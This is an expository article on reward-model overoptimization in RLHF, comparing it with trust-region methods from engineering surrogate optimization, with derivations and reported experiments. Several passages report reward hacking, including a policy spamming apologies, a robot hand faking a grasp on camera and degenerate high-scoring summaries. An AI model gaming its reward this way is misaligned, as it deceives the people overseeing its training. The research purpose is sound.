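# Limiting optimization against learned reward models: lessons from surrogate-based optimization

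## Learned rewards as approximations of human judgement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people judge to be good. A training run produces far more responses than people can read, so developers collect a limited number of human judgements, fit a second model to them, and use that model to grade the rest. The second model is the reward model, and its score, the proxy reward, takes very little compute to produce. The true reward is the quality developers actually want, as careful human judgement would assess it, and measuring it takes a lot of human effort. Because the proxy reward only approximates the true reward, a language model trained hard against the reward model can score higher while its responses get worse.

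Engineers have long used a similar arrangement in surrogate-based optimization. When a simulation takes too long to run thousands of times, they optimize a design against a faster approximation, called a surrogate, and occasionally check the results with the full simulation. The field has rules for deciding how far to trust the surrogate, some of which have convergence proofs. How useful these rules are for reward models depends on how closely the two situations match.

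Some tasks need no learned reward, because a program can check a mathematical answer or run code. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats such verifiable rewards as a complement to human feedback. A checker covers a narrow notion of quality that excludes helpfulness, safety and tone.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

The policy is the model being trained. Given a prompt *x*, it assigns each possible response *y* a probability π(*y*|*x*). Training starts from a reference policy, usually a language model already fine-tuned on examples of good responses. Developers sample two responses to the same prompt and ask a labeler which is better. Comparing two responses is easier than writing an ideal one, and people find it hard to give numerical grades consistently. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), which much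 later work builds on, released 64,832 such comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts.

To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a hidden reward *r* and makes the probability of preferring one response depend on the difference in rewards:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

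Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Developers typically build the reward model by replacing a language model's final layer with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the model's parameters to make the collected labels as probable as possible under the formula.

The formula uses only the difference between two responses' rewards, so the comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt, for example, changes none of the predicted preferences. If a response to one prompt scores 4 and a response to another scores 2, the scores alone are therefore not evidence that the first response is better. Stiennon and colleagues set the overall level by convention, shifting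 the scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero.

Policy training comes next. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. Stiennon and colleagues showed what can go wrong when they optimized one policy much too far against one of their smaller reward models. Its summaries roughly kept the gist of each post, but the writing was terrible. For a post whose author, aged 28, wanted to learn gymnastics, the summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and continued with misspelled complaints and an insult before ending with a plea for help. The summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent used nearly the same words.

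Overoptimization is the stage of training at which proxy reward still rises while true reward falls. In the summarization study, labelers preferred lightly optimized policies to the starting policy, but preferred the starting policy to heavily optimized ones. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a book on RLHF, Lambert distinguishes overoptimization, which comes from relying too heavily on an external signal, from overfitting, which comes from training on data that are too narrow.

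### KL divergence and the exponential tilt

The usual brake on policy training is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and the usual measure of movement is the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence. For a single prompt it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the responses the new policy gives, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response has become. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

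Suppose only two responses are possible, and the reference policy gives A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. A new policy gives each with probability 0.5. Its divergence from the reference policy is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or −0.29 + 0.80, about 0.51 nats. A policy that always answers B has a divergence of ln 10, about 2.30 nats. If the reference policy never gave B, any policy that sometimes did would have infinite divergence from it. Swapping the two policies in the formula changes the divergence for the even split from 0.51 to 0.37 nats.

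The KL penalty enters the training objective with a coefficient β:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

This objective has an exact solution, and Rafailov and colleagues set out the derivation in a few lines. First write the divergence as a sum and bring the reward inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

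The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Call its sum Z and divide by it:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Substituting π* into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Z does not depend on the policy being optimized, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*. This policy is the exponential tilt of the reference policy, obtained by multiplying each reference probability by the exponential of 1/β times the reward and then renormalizing. The factor 1/β is the tilt strength, so a small penalty coefficient β means a strong tilt.

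In the two-response example, let A have reward 0 and B reward 1. A tilt strength of 1 raises the probability of B from 10% to 23%, a strength of 2.2 raises it to 50%, and a strength of 5 raises it to 94%. At a strength of 2.2, the objective is 0.27 for the even split, 0.10 for the reference policy and −0.05 for always answering B, so always answering B is worse than keeping the reference policy.

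The per-prompt constant that the comparisons do not determine has no effect here, because it multiplies every term by the same factor and dividing by Z cancels that factor.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update in which the reference policy is the prior, the exponentiated reward serves as evidence, and the tilted policy is the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same identity to whole sequences of an agent's actions. The solution is still hard to compute because Z is a sum over every possible response. The derivation also allows the policy to be any distribution, while a real policy is a neural network with limited flexibility and a finite training budget. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty moves toward the exponential tilt but may stop well short of it.

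### The engineer's version of the problem

An engineer who wants to lower the drag of a wing can use a fine-grained simulation of the airflow, which takes a night to run, or a coarse one, which takes seconds and is roughly right. Because aerospace design depends on long-running simulations, *Recent advances in surrogate-based optimization* (Forrester and Keane, 2009) reviews substitutes that take less computation. Solving the full equations of fluid flow inside an optimization loop can take too much computation to be practical, according to *Variable-fidelity models in optimization of simulation-based systems*, a talk on managing models of differing accuracy. So the engineer adjusts the wing using the coarse simulation, runs the fine one on the result, corrects the coarse one to agree with it at the new design, and repeats the process.

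In *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models* (1998), Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues described this loop and identified two gaps in it. It didn't specify what the engineer should do when a design that looks better on the approximation turns out to be no better in truth, or how the approximation's record of good and bad predictions should determine the amount of optimizing done before the next check. They observed that researchers in structural design had mostly analyzed whether the optimizer would solve the approximate problem, although the aim was to solve the original one. When a design fails the check, the engineer can build a better approximation or optimize less on the current one. Their method takes the second, more modest option by shortening the next step.

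The parts of this loop correspond to the parts of RLHF as follows.

| Engineering design | Language-model training |
|---|---|
| Design | Policy |
| Expensive simulation | Human labels |
| Surrogate | Reward model |
| Step length | Size of the policy change, often in KL divergence |

Liu and colleagues call the learned reward a surrogate for the utility that the policy is meant to serve. It plays the same role as a surrogate in engineering, but theorems proved in one field do not automatically hold in the other. Engineers usually minimize a quantity such as drag, weight or cost, whereas RLHF maximizes reward. An engineering surrogate also evaluates a design directly, as a single point, while a reward model scores one response at a time, so the surrogate value of a policy is an average of scores over many prompts and responses.

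Human labels are noisy, whereas an expensive simulation run twice on the same wing normally returns the same number. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers carefully, but the labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, and researchers agreed with one another on 73%. This noise means that confirming a small gain takes many labels. The standard error of a win rate near one half is about 0.5/√*n* for *n* independent comparisons, so it takes about 2,500 labels to distinguish, at two standard errors, a policy that beats its predecessor 52% of the time from one that ties with it. Some of the disagreement also reflects real differences of opinion among labelers, which the standard Bradley-Terry model treats as chance.

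The other difference is that developers often train the reward model once and then freeze it, which removes the step where the engineer corrects the surrogate. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the reward model will then typically be inaccurate away from its training data, which is where optimization moves the policy. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a run in which the reward model had learned to score apologies highly. The policy apologized more and more, and training collapsed. Because the reward model was fixed, nothing in the training loop could correct the error. Developers don't have to freeze the reward model, however. Stiennon and colleagues alternated between gathering batches of new comparisons and retraining on everything collected so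 far.

### Three ways a learned reward can be wrong

A proxy reward can differ from what people want for several reasons, which need different remedies. Lambert considers it an open question which errors in the training process cause the familiar bad behaviour of overtrained chat models.

The reward model may fit its data badly because it is too small to represent the labelers' preferences or has too few comparisons to learn them from. These errors show up on held-out comparisons before anyone trains a policy, and more data or a larger model reduces them slowly. In the summarization study, doubling the data raised held-out accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the size of the reward model raised it by about 1.8%. Some errors are biased in one direction, such as toward longer summaries. When labelers improved a summary by making it shorter, the larger reward model gave the improved version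 the higher score only 62.6% of the time, whereas human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time. Training a policy on those scores therefore gives it an incentive to write longer summaries.

A reward model can also fit its data well and fail on new outputs. Casper and colleagues note that many reward functions can fit the same comparisons, even with unlimited data, and may score outputs outside that data differently. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an example from mathematical problem-solving. A long response full of step-by-step working reached the 99.8th percentile of reward scores, although its answer was wrong and in the wrong format. A separate measure of novelty flagged it as unlike the training data.

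Good average accuracy offers little protection here. If the proxy reward is the true reward plus an error, the exponential tilt multiplies each response's probability by an exponential of the error as well as an exponential of the true reward. Suppose all responses are equally good and the reward model is exact, except that it scores one rare type, with probability 1 in 10,000 under the reference policy, 5 points too high. The average error is 0.0005, which no ordinary test would detect. Yet the rare type makes up 1.5% of the tilted policy's responses at a tilt strength of 1 and 69% at a tilt strength of 2.

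Finally, the labels may fail to express what people want, because labelers record what they approve of, which is not always what is beneficial. Casper and colleagues recount an experiment in which people trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object by judging flat video images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked like grasping. A reward model that predicted those judgements perfectly would have rewarded the same behaviour.

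Comparisons can mislead even when nothing tricks the evaluators. Casper and colleagues imagine two kinds of response. Evaluators always score the first kind 1. They score the second kind 10 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest, when they overlook its value. The first kind wins 60% of comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry model gives it a reward 0.41 higher, although the second is worth more on average.

Surrogate theory addresses bad fit and failure on new outputs, because both appear as a disagreement between the surrogate's score and the score it approximates. Its central device, the ratio test, detects that disagreement by dividing the actual improvement by the improvement the surrogate predicted. Faulty labels produce no such disagreement, because labels take the place of the high-fidelity simulation, which the convergence proofs treat as the truth. An engineer whose most accurate simulation leaves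 out ice on the wing can follow every rule correctly, pass every check, and still design a wing that performs very well in dry air but may perform badly when ice forms.

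## How true reward rises and then falls under optimization

Optimization pressure is how hard a procedure pushes a policy toward high proxy reward. Researchers usually measure it by the KL divergence of the policy from the reference policy. The number of training steps is the easiest measure, but step counts are hard to compare between runs because how far a step moves the policy depends on settings such as the learning rate.

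Best-of-*n* sampling applies pressure without any training. It draws *n* responses from the reference policy, scores them with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score, so a larger *n* means more pressure. To express *n* as a KL divergence, rank all possible responses by proxy reward and let *u*, between 0 and 1, be a response's position in the ranking. For a single draw, *u* is uniform. The best of *n* draws falls below a position *t* only if all *n* draws do, which has probability *t*ⁿ, so its density is *n u*ⁿ⁻¹. Its divergence from the uniform density is

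$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This gives 1.84 nats for *n* = 16 and 5.91 nats for *n* = 1000.

The formula is in general only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, although many papers had treated it as exact. For a model with two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large *n* becomes. The formula is nearly exact when the draws almost never repeat. If no response has probability above δ, the error is at most 2*n*(*n* − 1)δ, so for *n* = 1000 the error stays within 0.01 nats if δ is 5 in a billion. Paragraph-length responses are typically far less probable than that, unlike one-word answers.

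### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment

Measuring true reward at many levels of optimization pressure takes more labels than people can reasonably supply. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced human labelers with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. After holding out 10% of the pairs for testing, they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-*n*, and scored the results with the gold model.

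They shifted the gold scores so that the reference policy averaged zero, and scaled them to a standard deviation of 1. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in the policy, so they plotted gold scores against its square root, *d*. Two formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The coefficients *a* and *b* differ between the two methods and between reward models. The best-of-*n* formula, chosen using data up to *n* = 1000, correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula has infinite slope at *d* = 0, so it cannot be right for very small *d*.

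Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-*n*, *a* − 2*bd* = 0, so the peak is at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and its height is *a*²/(4*b*). For reinforcement learning, *a* − *b* ln *d* − *b* = 0, so the peak is at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1) and its height is *b* exp(*a*/*b* − 1).

For example, with invented coefficients *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.15, true reward under best-of-*n* peaks at *d* = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats and *n* of about 147.

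| *n* | KL (nats) | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.54 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.57 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.40 |

True reward falls slowly as *n* increases because KL grows only with the logarithm of *n*. Erasing the whole gain would take a KL of 16 nats, or about 24 million samples per prompt.

For reinforcement learning with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.25, the gain peaks at 0.68 when *d* = *e*, or 7.4 nats, and falls back to zero at 55 nats. The peak's location is sensitive to the coefficients. If the true ratio *a*/*b* is 2 but a developer estimates it as 2.2, the predicted peak moves from 7.4 to 11 nats. This error lowers the score only slightly, to 0.66, because the curve is flat near its top.

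Larger proxy reward models did better. In reinforcement learning, *a* hardly changed with the size of the proxy, while *b* fell smoothly, so the peak was higher and came at a larger KL. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-*n* to reach the same proxy reward. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL is a poor way to compare optimization pressure between methods, because policy changes unrelated to reward also increase it. The two methods looked much more alike when compared by proxy reward. Most of their training runs had no KL penalty, and adding one had about the same effect on gold scores as stopping earlier.

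### Why the curve turns down

Random error in the proxy doesn't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with mean zero. A response with proxy reward *s* then has an expected true reward of

$$s \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in proxy reward is real. True reward then rises more slowly than the proxy predicts but never falls, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to failures outside the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. They interpret *a* as reflecting ordinary noise and *b* as reflecting these failures, though they did not measure the two causes separately.

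In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced a fall in true reward. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and set the proxy reward equal to the true reward, except among the top few percent of scores, where a higher proxy reward meant a lower true reward. They then used best-of-*n* sampling, which picks the response with the highest proxy reward out of *n*. True reward rose with *n* and then fell. If the top 5% of scores are wrong in this way, best-of-14 picks from them about half the time and best-of-50 does so 92% of the time.

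An imperfect proxy does not always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example in which the proxy is the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but leaves the ranking correct, so best-of-*n* cannot make the responses worse on average. Khalaf and colleagues describe three other possible shapes: steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by a recovery.

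### The same shape without a separate reward model

Direct alignment algorithms train a policy on comparisons without first fitting a reward model. They invert the exponential tilt to express the reward in terms of the policy. If a policy is optimal for some reward under a KL penalty, that reward must equal β ln(π/π_ref) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Training adjusts the policy until this implied reward fits the comparisons.

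Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three direct alignment algorithms (DPO, IPO and SLiC) on about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven values of β. In place of a gold score, they used the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to those in the dataset.

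Win rates again rose and then fell as KL increased. Runs with a weak KL constraint often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in *d*, the form of their best-of-*n* formula, fitted about equally well. The results therefore support a rise and then a fall, but don't favour either formula. Each win rate came from 256 prompts, which implies a standard error of about 3 percentage points for win rates near 50%, so small differences in fit are hard to interpret.

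These algorithms never query a reward model on new responses, so the reason they overoptimize is less obvious. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the comparisons constrain only the responses they contain. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy, and the data contain one label preferring the first to the second and one preferring the second to the first. The loss is lowest whenever the policy makes the first two equally probable. This is true of a policy that gives each of them half the time, but also of one that almost always gives the third response, which no labeler has seen, and gives the other two equally rarely.

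### How the KL budget depends on the number of comparisons

More comparisons should make a reward model safe to optimize further. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance and that more data helped after that, but they found no clean formula for the effect. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one for a simplified model with four assumptions:

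- Each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.
- A prompt makes each response admissible with probability *p*, independently of the others and of the rewards and labels.
- There are at most *M* comparisons, between pairs chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of the prompt to come. The labels are either always correct or follow the Bradley-Terry model.
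- The reference policy takes no account of reward, so its average reward is μ.

Let *K* be the KL budget, meaning the largest average divergence the policy may have from the reference policy. No policy can then improve on the reference policy's average true reward by more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The first term limits how much reward any policy can gain by moving *K* nats, even with perfect knowledge of the rewards. It grows with √*K*, which matches the nearly straight start of the best-of-*n* curve plotted against *d*. The second term reflects the limited data. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* responses, of which about 2*pM* are admissible for a given prompt. The best of that many normal draws lies roughly σ√(2 ln(2*pM*)) above the mean.

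Aouad and colleagues also prove a lower bound. If *p*√(2*M*) is at least 4 and there are at least √(2*M*) possible responses, then for some choice of comparison pairs, reference policy and proxy, optimizing the proxy within the budget gains at least

$$c\,\sigma\sqrt{\min\{K,\ \ln(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$$

The constant *c* is universal when the labels are correct and depends on the ratio of label noise to σ when they are noisy. For fixed *p*, both bounds grow like √min{*K*, ln *M*}. When *K* and *p*√(2*M*) both grow without limit, *c* can be taken arbitrarily close to √2, and the bounds come within a factor of about √2 of each other.

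The recommended budget *K* grows in proportion to ln(*pM*), which is very slow. Ten times as many comparisons raise the point where the upper bound levels off by only about 2.3 nats. A developer can't choose a specific budget from this growth rate alone. With *p* = 0.01 and 100,000 comparisons, the upper bound stops rising at 7.6 nats and the lower bound at 1.5. Nobody knows what *p* would be for a real language model.

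In the model, true reward also plateaus rather than falls when the proxy is optimized past the useful budget, because the proxy in the lower-bound proof is the expected true reward given the labels. The warning that a larger budget risks overoptimization depends on real proxies being worse than this one.

Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-*n* reached. With correct labels, a constant plus a multiple of √ln *M* explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. For the smallest proxy, ln *M* without the square root did almost as well. The gold scores were not normally distributed on the four prompts they examined, so the pattern seems to hold despite some departure from the assumptions. The experiments did not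 test whether the KL at the peak grows like ln *M*, which a developer would need to know to set a budget.

### Stopping early under a bound on reward error

A developer who can measure true reward during training can watch for its peak and stop there. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) derives a stopping rule for cases where true reward can't be measured during training. The rule requires a bound on how far the proxy reward can differ from the true reward.

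The analysis covers problems with finitely many states and actions. A vector η lists how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The policy's expected total reward is the dot product of η and a vector of rewards. If the task is a single response to one prompt, η is the list of response probabilities. The analysis requires an upper bound θ on the angle between the true and proxy reward vectors, after both are projected onto the directions in which η can vary.

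At first, training can move η straight toward higher proxy reward, which also raises true reward if θ is below 90°. But an action cannot have a frequency below zero, so η eventually reaches the edge of what is possible and has to turn along it. Call the angle between its new direction and the proxy reward φ. The true reward may point up to θ further away, so it is certain not to fall only while φ + θ is at most 90°, or equivalently while cos φ is at least sin θ. The developer can calculate cos φ without knowing the true reward, because it is the proxy reward gained per unit of movement in η, divided by the length of the projected proxy vector *r*. Writing *J* for expected total proxy reward, the rule is to stop before the first step for which

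$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1}) - J(\pi_i)}{\|\eta_{i+1} - \eta_i\|\,\|r\|} < \sin\theta$$

With θ = 30°, training stops when the gain per unit of movement drops below half its maximum. (The pseudocode in the paper has this inequality the wrong way round, but the formal statement is correct.)

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. True reward ended below an earlier peak in 19.3% of experiments without the rule and in none with it, but the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. It loses reward because it guards against the worst case, stopping as soon as any reward within the angle θ would start to fall, although most of the others would still be rising. In about four-fifths of the experiments there was no fall to prevent, so stopping early could only lose reward.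 The losses were smaller when θ was small.

Training only stops too soon if the chosen θ is too large, but if θ is smaller than the real angle, true reward may fall as much as it would have without the rule. These tests did not include language models, for which η is far too large to compute exactly and would have to be estimated from samples. Estimating θ directly would also require some measurements of true reward.

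### Gold models and new systems

Most of this evidence uses a gold model in place of human judgement, and gold models make mistakes. When Gao and colleagues tested the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the response that a small proxy scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. The highest out of 30,000 was an answer about potholes damaging vehicles, which the gold model scored higher, at 0.55. A proxy may also share errors with the gold model that labeled its training data, and the gold scores will not show the harm from exploiting those errors.

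In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using smaller models as judges and a 32-billion-parameter gold model to rate the results. Judges that reasoned before deciding agreed with the gold model more often on held-out pairs, but judges that gave only a verdict produced policies with higher peak ratings in seven of eight settings. A different judge preferred the verdict-only policies in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to confirm the advantage. In one of the settings where the gold model favoured the verdict-only policy, 94% of that policy's stories opened with the same line.

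Some evidence does not depend on gold models, such as the human judgements of overoptimized summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' study. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) measures whether simulated selection leads robot-control models to complete tasks and respect safety constraints. As *n* grew, selection increasingly favoured actions whose predicted scores were too high.

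The rise and fall of true reward has been reproduced in other systems more consistently than the details of the curve. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reproduces Gao and colleagues' trends with open models and a different gold model. However, its best-of-*n* experiments used data in which 25% of the labels were wrong, because the fall was otherwise hard to see at feasible values of *n*.

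The effect of policy size has varied more. Gao and colleagues found that true reward peaked at almost the same KL for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, larger models resisted overoptimization better, perhaps because a larger policy there also means a larger implicit reward model. Raychev and colleagues saw the opposite with judges that reasoned before scoring. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, and the two smaller ones around step 460, near the end of training. Using the stopping point of either of the two smallest policies would have meant training the largest more than three times too long.

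## How trust-region methods manage an approximate model

A stopping point tuned on one policy can be badly wrong for the next. Trust-region methods, which Alexandrov and colleagues applied to engineering surrogates, do not use one. They optimize the surrogate over a limited distance, measure the true objective at the result, and use that measurement to set the next distance, shortening it if the surrogate's prediction was bad.

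### One round of the algorithm

With the signs reversed to match RLHF, so that higher is better, let *f* be the true objective, *x* the current design, *m* the surrogate and Δ the trust radius. The trust region contains every design within a distance Δ of *x*. Each round goes as follows:

1. Build a surrogate *m* with the same value and gradient as *f* at *x*.
2. Search the trust region for a step *s* that raises the surrogate's value.
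3. Evaluate the true objective at *x* + *s*.
4. Divide the actual improvement by the predicted improvement.
5. Move to *x* + *s* if the ratio is high enough, and otherwise stay at *x*.
6. Enlarge, keep or shrink the radius, depending on the ratio.
7. Rebuild the surrogate around the current design and start again.

The ratio in the fourth step is

$$\rho = \frac{f(x+s) - f(x)}{m(x+s) - m(x)}$$

It equals 1 when the prediction was exact and 0.5 when half the predicted improvement appeared, and it is negative when the new design is worse than the old one. Dakota's *Surrogate-Based Local Minimization*, part of the manual for an engineering optimization toolkit, gives these sample rules:

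| Ratio | New design | Trust radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or below | Reject | Halve |
| Above 0, up to 0.25 | Accept | Halve |
| Between 0.25 and 0.75 | Accept | Keep |
| From 0.75 to 1.25 | Accept | Double |
| Above 1.25 | Accept | Keep |

Users can change all these numbers. Alexandrov and colleagues give 0.10 and 0.75 as typical thresholds for shrinking and expanding the region. They also expand it when the improvement is much greater than predicted, because they aim to find better designs and a surrogate that underestimates improvement still leads to them. Dakota's sample rules class such a surrogate as only moderately accurate and keep the radius unchanged. By default, Dakota uses a filter to decide whether to accept a design, comparing constraint violations as well as objective values.

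For a small example, let the true objective be *f*(*x*) = 6*x* − *x*², which peaks at 9 when *x* = 3. The surrogate is a straight line with the correct height and slope at the current design, so it always predicts that going further is better. Starting from *x* = 0 with a radius of 8, Dakota's rules give:

| Current *x* | Radius | Proposed *x* | Predicted gain | Actual gain | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
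| 0 | 8 | 8 | 48 | −16 | −0.33 | Reject, halve |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 24 | 8 | 0.33 | Accept, keep |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | −8 | −1 | Reject, halve |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | Reject, halve |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | Accept, keep |

The method reaches the peak after testing five new designs, although none of its surrogates had a peak. (Landing on it exactly is a result of the round numbers.)

### Move limits, line searches and better surrogates

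Engineers already used move limits, which cap each change to a design as a trust radius does, but which the engineer sets and updates by intuition. Alexandrov and colleagues accepted that move limits can work well in practice, but knew of no convergence proof for an algorithm that uses them. In the example, suppose the engineer always allows a change of up to 4. The surrogate leads from 0 to 4 and then from 4 back to 0. An engineer who accepts every proposal alternates between these two designs forever, and one who rejects worse designs stays at 4, short of the peak. In RLHF, a KL limit is closer to a move limit than to a trust radius if the developer never revises it using measured true reward.

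After a bad step, a trust-region method optimizes the surrogate again within a smaller region, which can change the direction of the step as well as its length. A simpler method, called a line search, goes partway back along the straight line to the old design. This works when the line starts out uphill, but Alexandrov and colleagues point out that optimizing a general surrogate may not produce such a line. Suppose *f* rises toward the east, and the surrogate's optimizer first goes east, then follows a curved ridge to a point north-west of the start. The straight line from the start to that point heads partly west, so even a very short move along it can make the design worse.

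The ratio can also help an engineer choose a surrogate. If predictions have been very good, an approximation that takes less computation may be enough, and if the radius would otherwise have to shrink, a more accurate one may be worth the extra computation. Alexandrov and colleagues suggested both uses but left their practical value to future work.

### What the convergence theorem requires

The theorem for trust-region methods guarantees what mathematicians call global convergence. The term means that the method approaches a stationary point from any starting design, and does not mean that it finds the best design overall. A stationary point may be only a local peak, or a flat place that is not a peak at all. Alexandrov and colleagues adapt a result that the mathematician M. J. D. Powell proved in 1975. Restated for maximization, its conditions are:

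- The true objective has an upper limit, and its gradient varies smoothly enough (technically, it is uniformly continuous).
- In every round, the surrogate agrees with the true objective in value and gradient at the current design: *m*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) and ∇*m*(*x*) = ∇*f*(*x*).
- Each step achieves a sufficient predicted improvement.
- The surrogates' curvature, meaning the size of their second derivatives, stays below one fixed limit in every round.

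Sufficient predicted improvement means that, for some positive constants κ and *C* that are the same in every round,

$$m(x+s) - m(x) \ \ge\ \kappa\,\|\nabla f(x)\|\,\min\!\left(\Delta,\ \frac{\|\nabla f(x)\|}{C}\right)$$

Roughly, the step must achieve a fixed fraction of the improvement that the surrogate predicts for a move straight uphill. The engineer therefore doesn't have to find the surrogate's exact maximum, which could take a lot of computation.

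The strength of the conclusion depends on the acceptance rule. If the method accepts a step only when the ratio exceeds some fixed positive threshold, the true gradients at the successive designs *x*₁, *x*₂, … tend to zero:

$$\lim_{k\to\infty} \|\nabla f(x_k)\| = 0$$

If a trust-region method accepts every improvement, however small, the convergence theorem guarantees only that the gradient repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to zero, and it may grow large in between. *Structural conditions on trust-region radius updates. Part I* (Rieussec and Bastin, 2026) describes a one-dimensional example in which such a method cycles among three points, two of which are not stationary. Dakota's sample rules accept any positive ratio of actual to predicted improvement, so on their own they guarantee only this weaker form of convergence.

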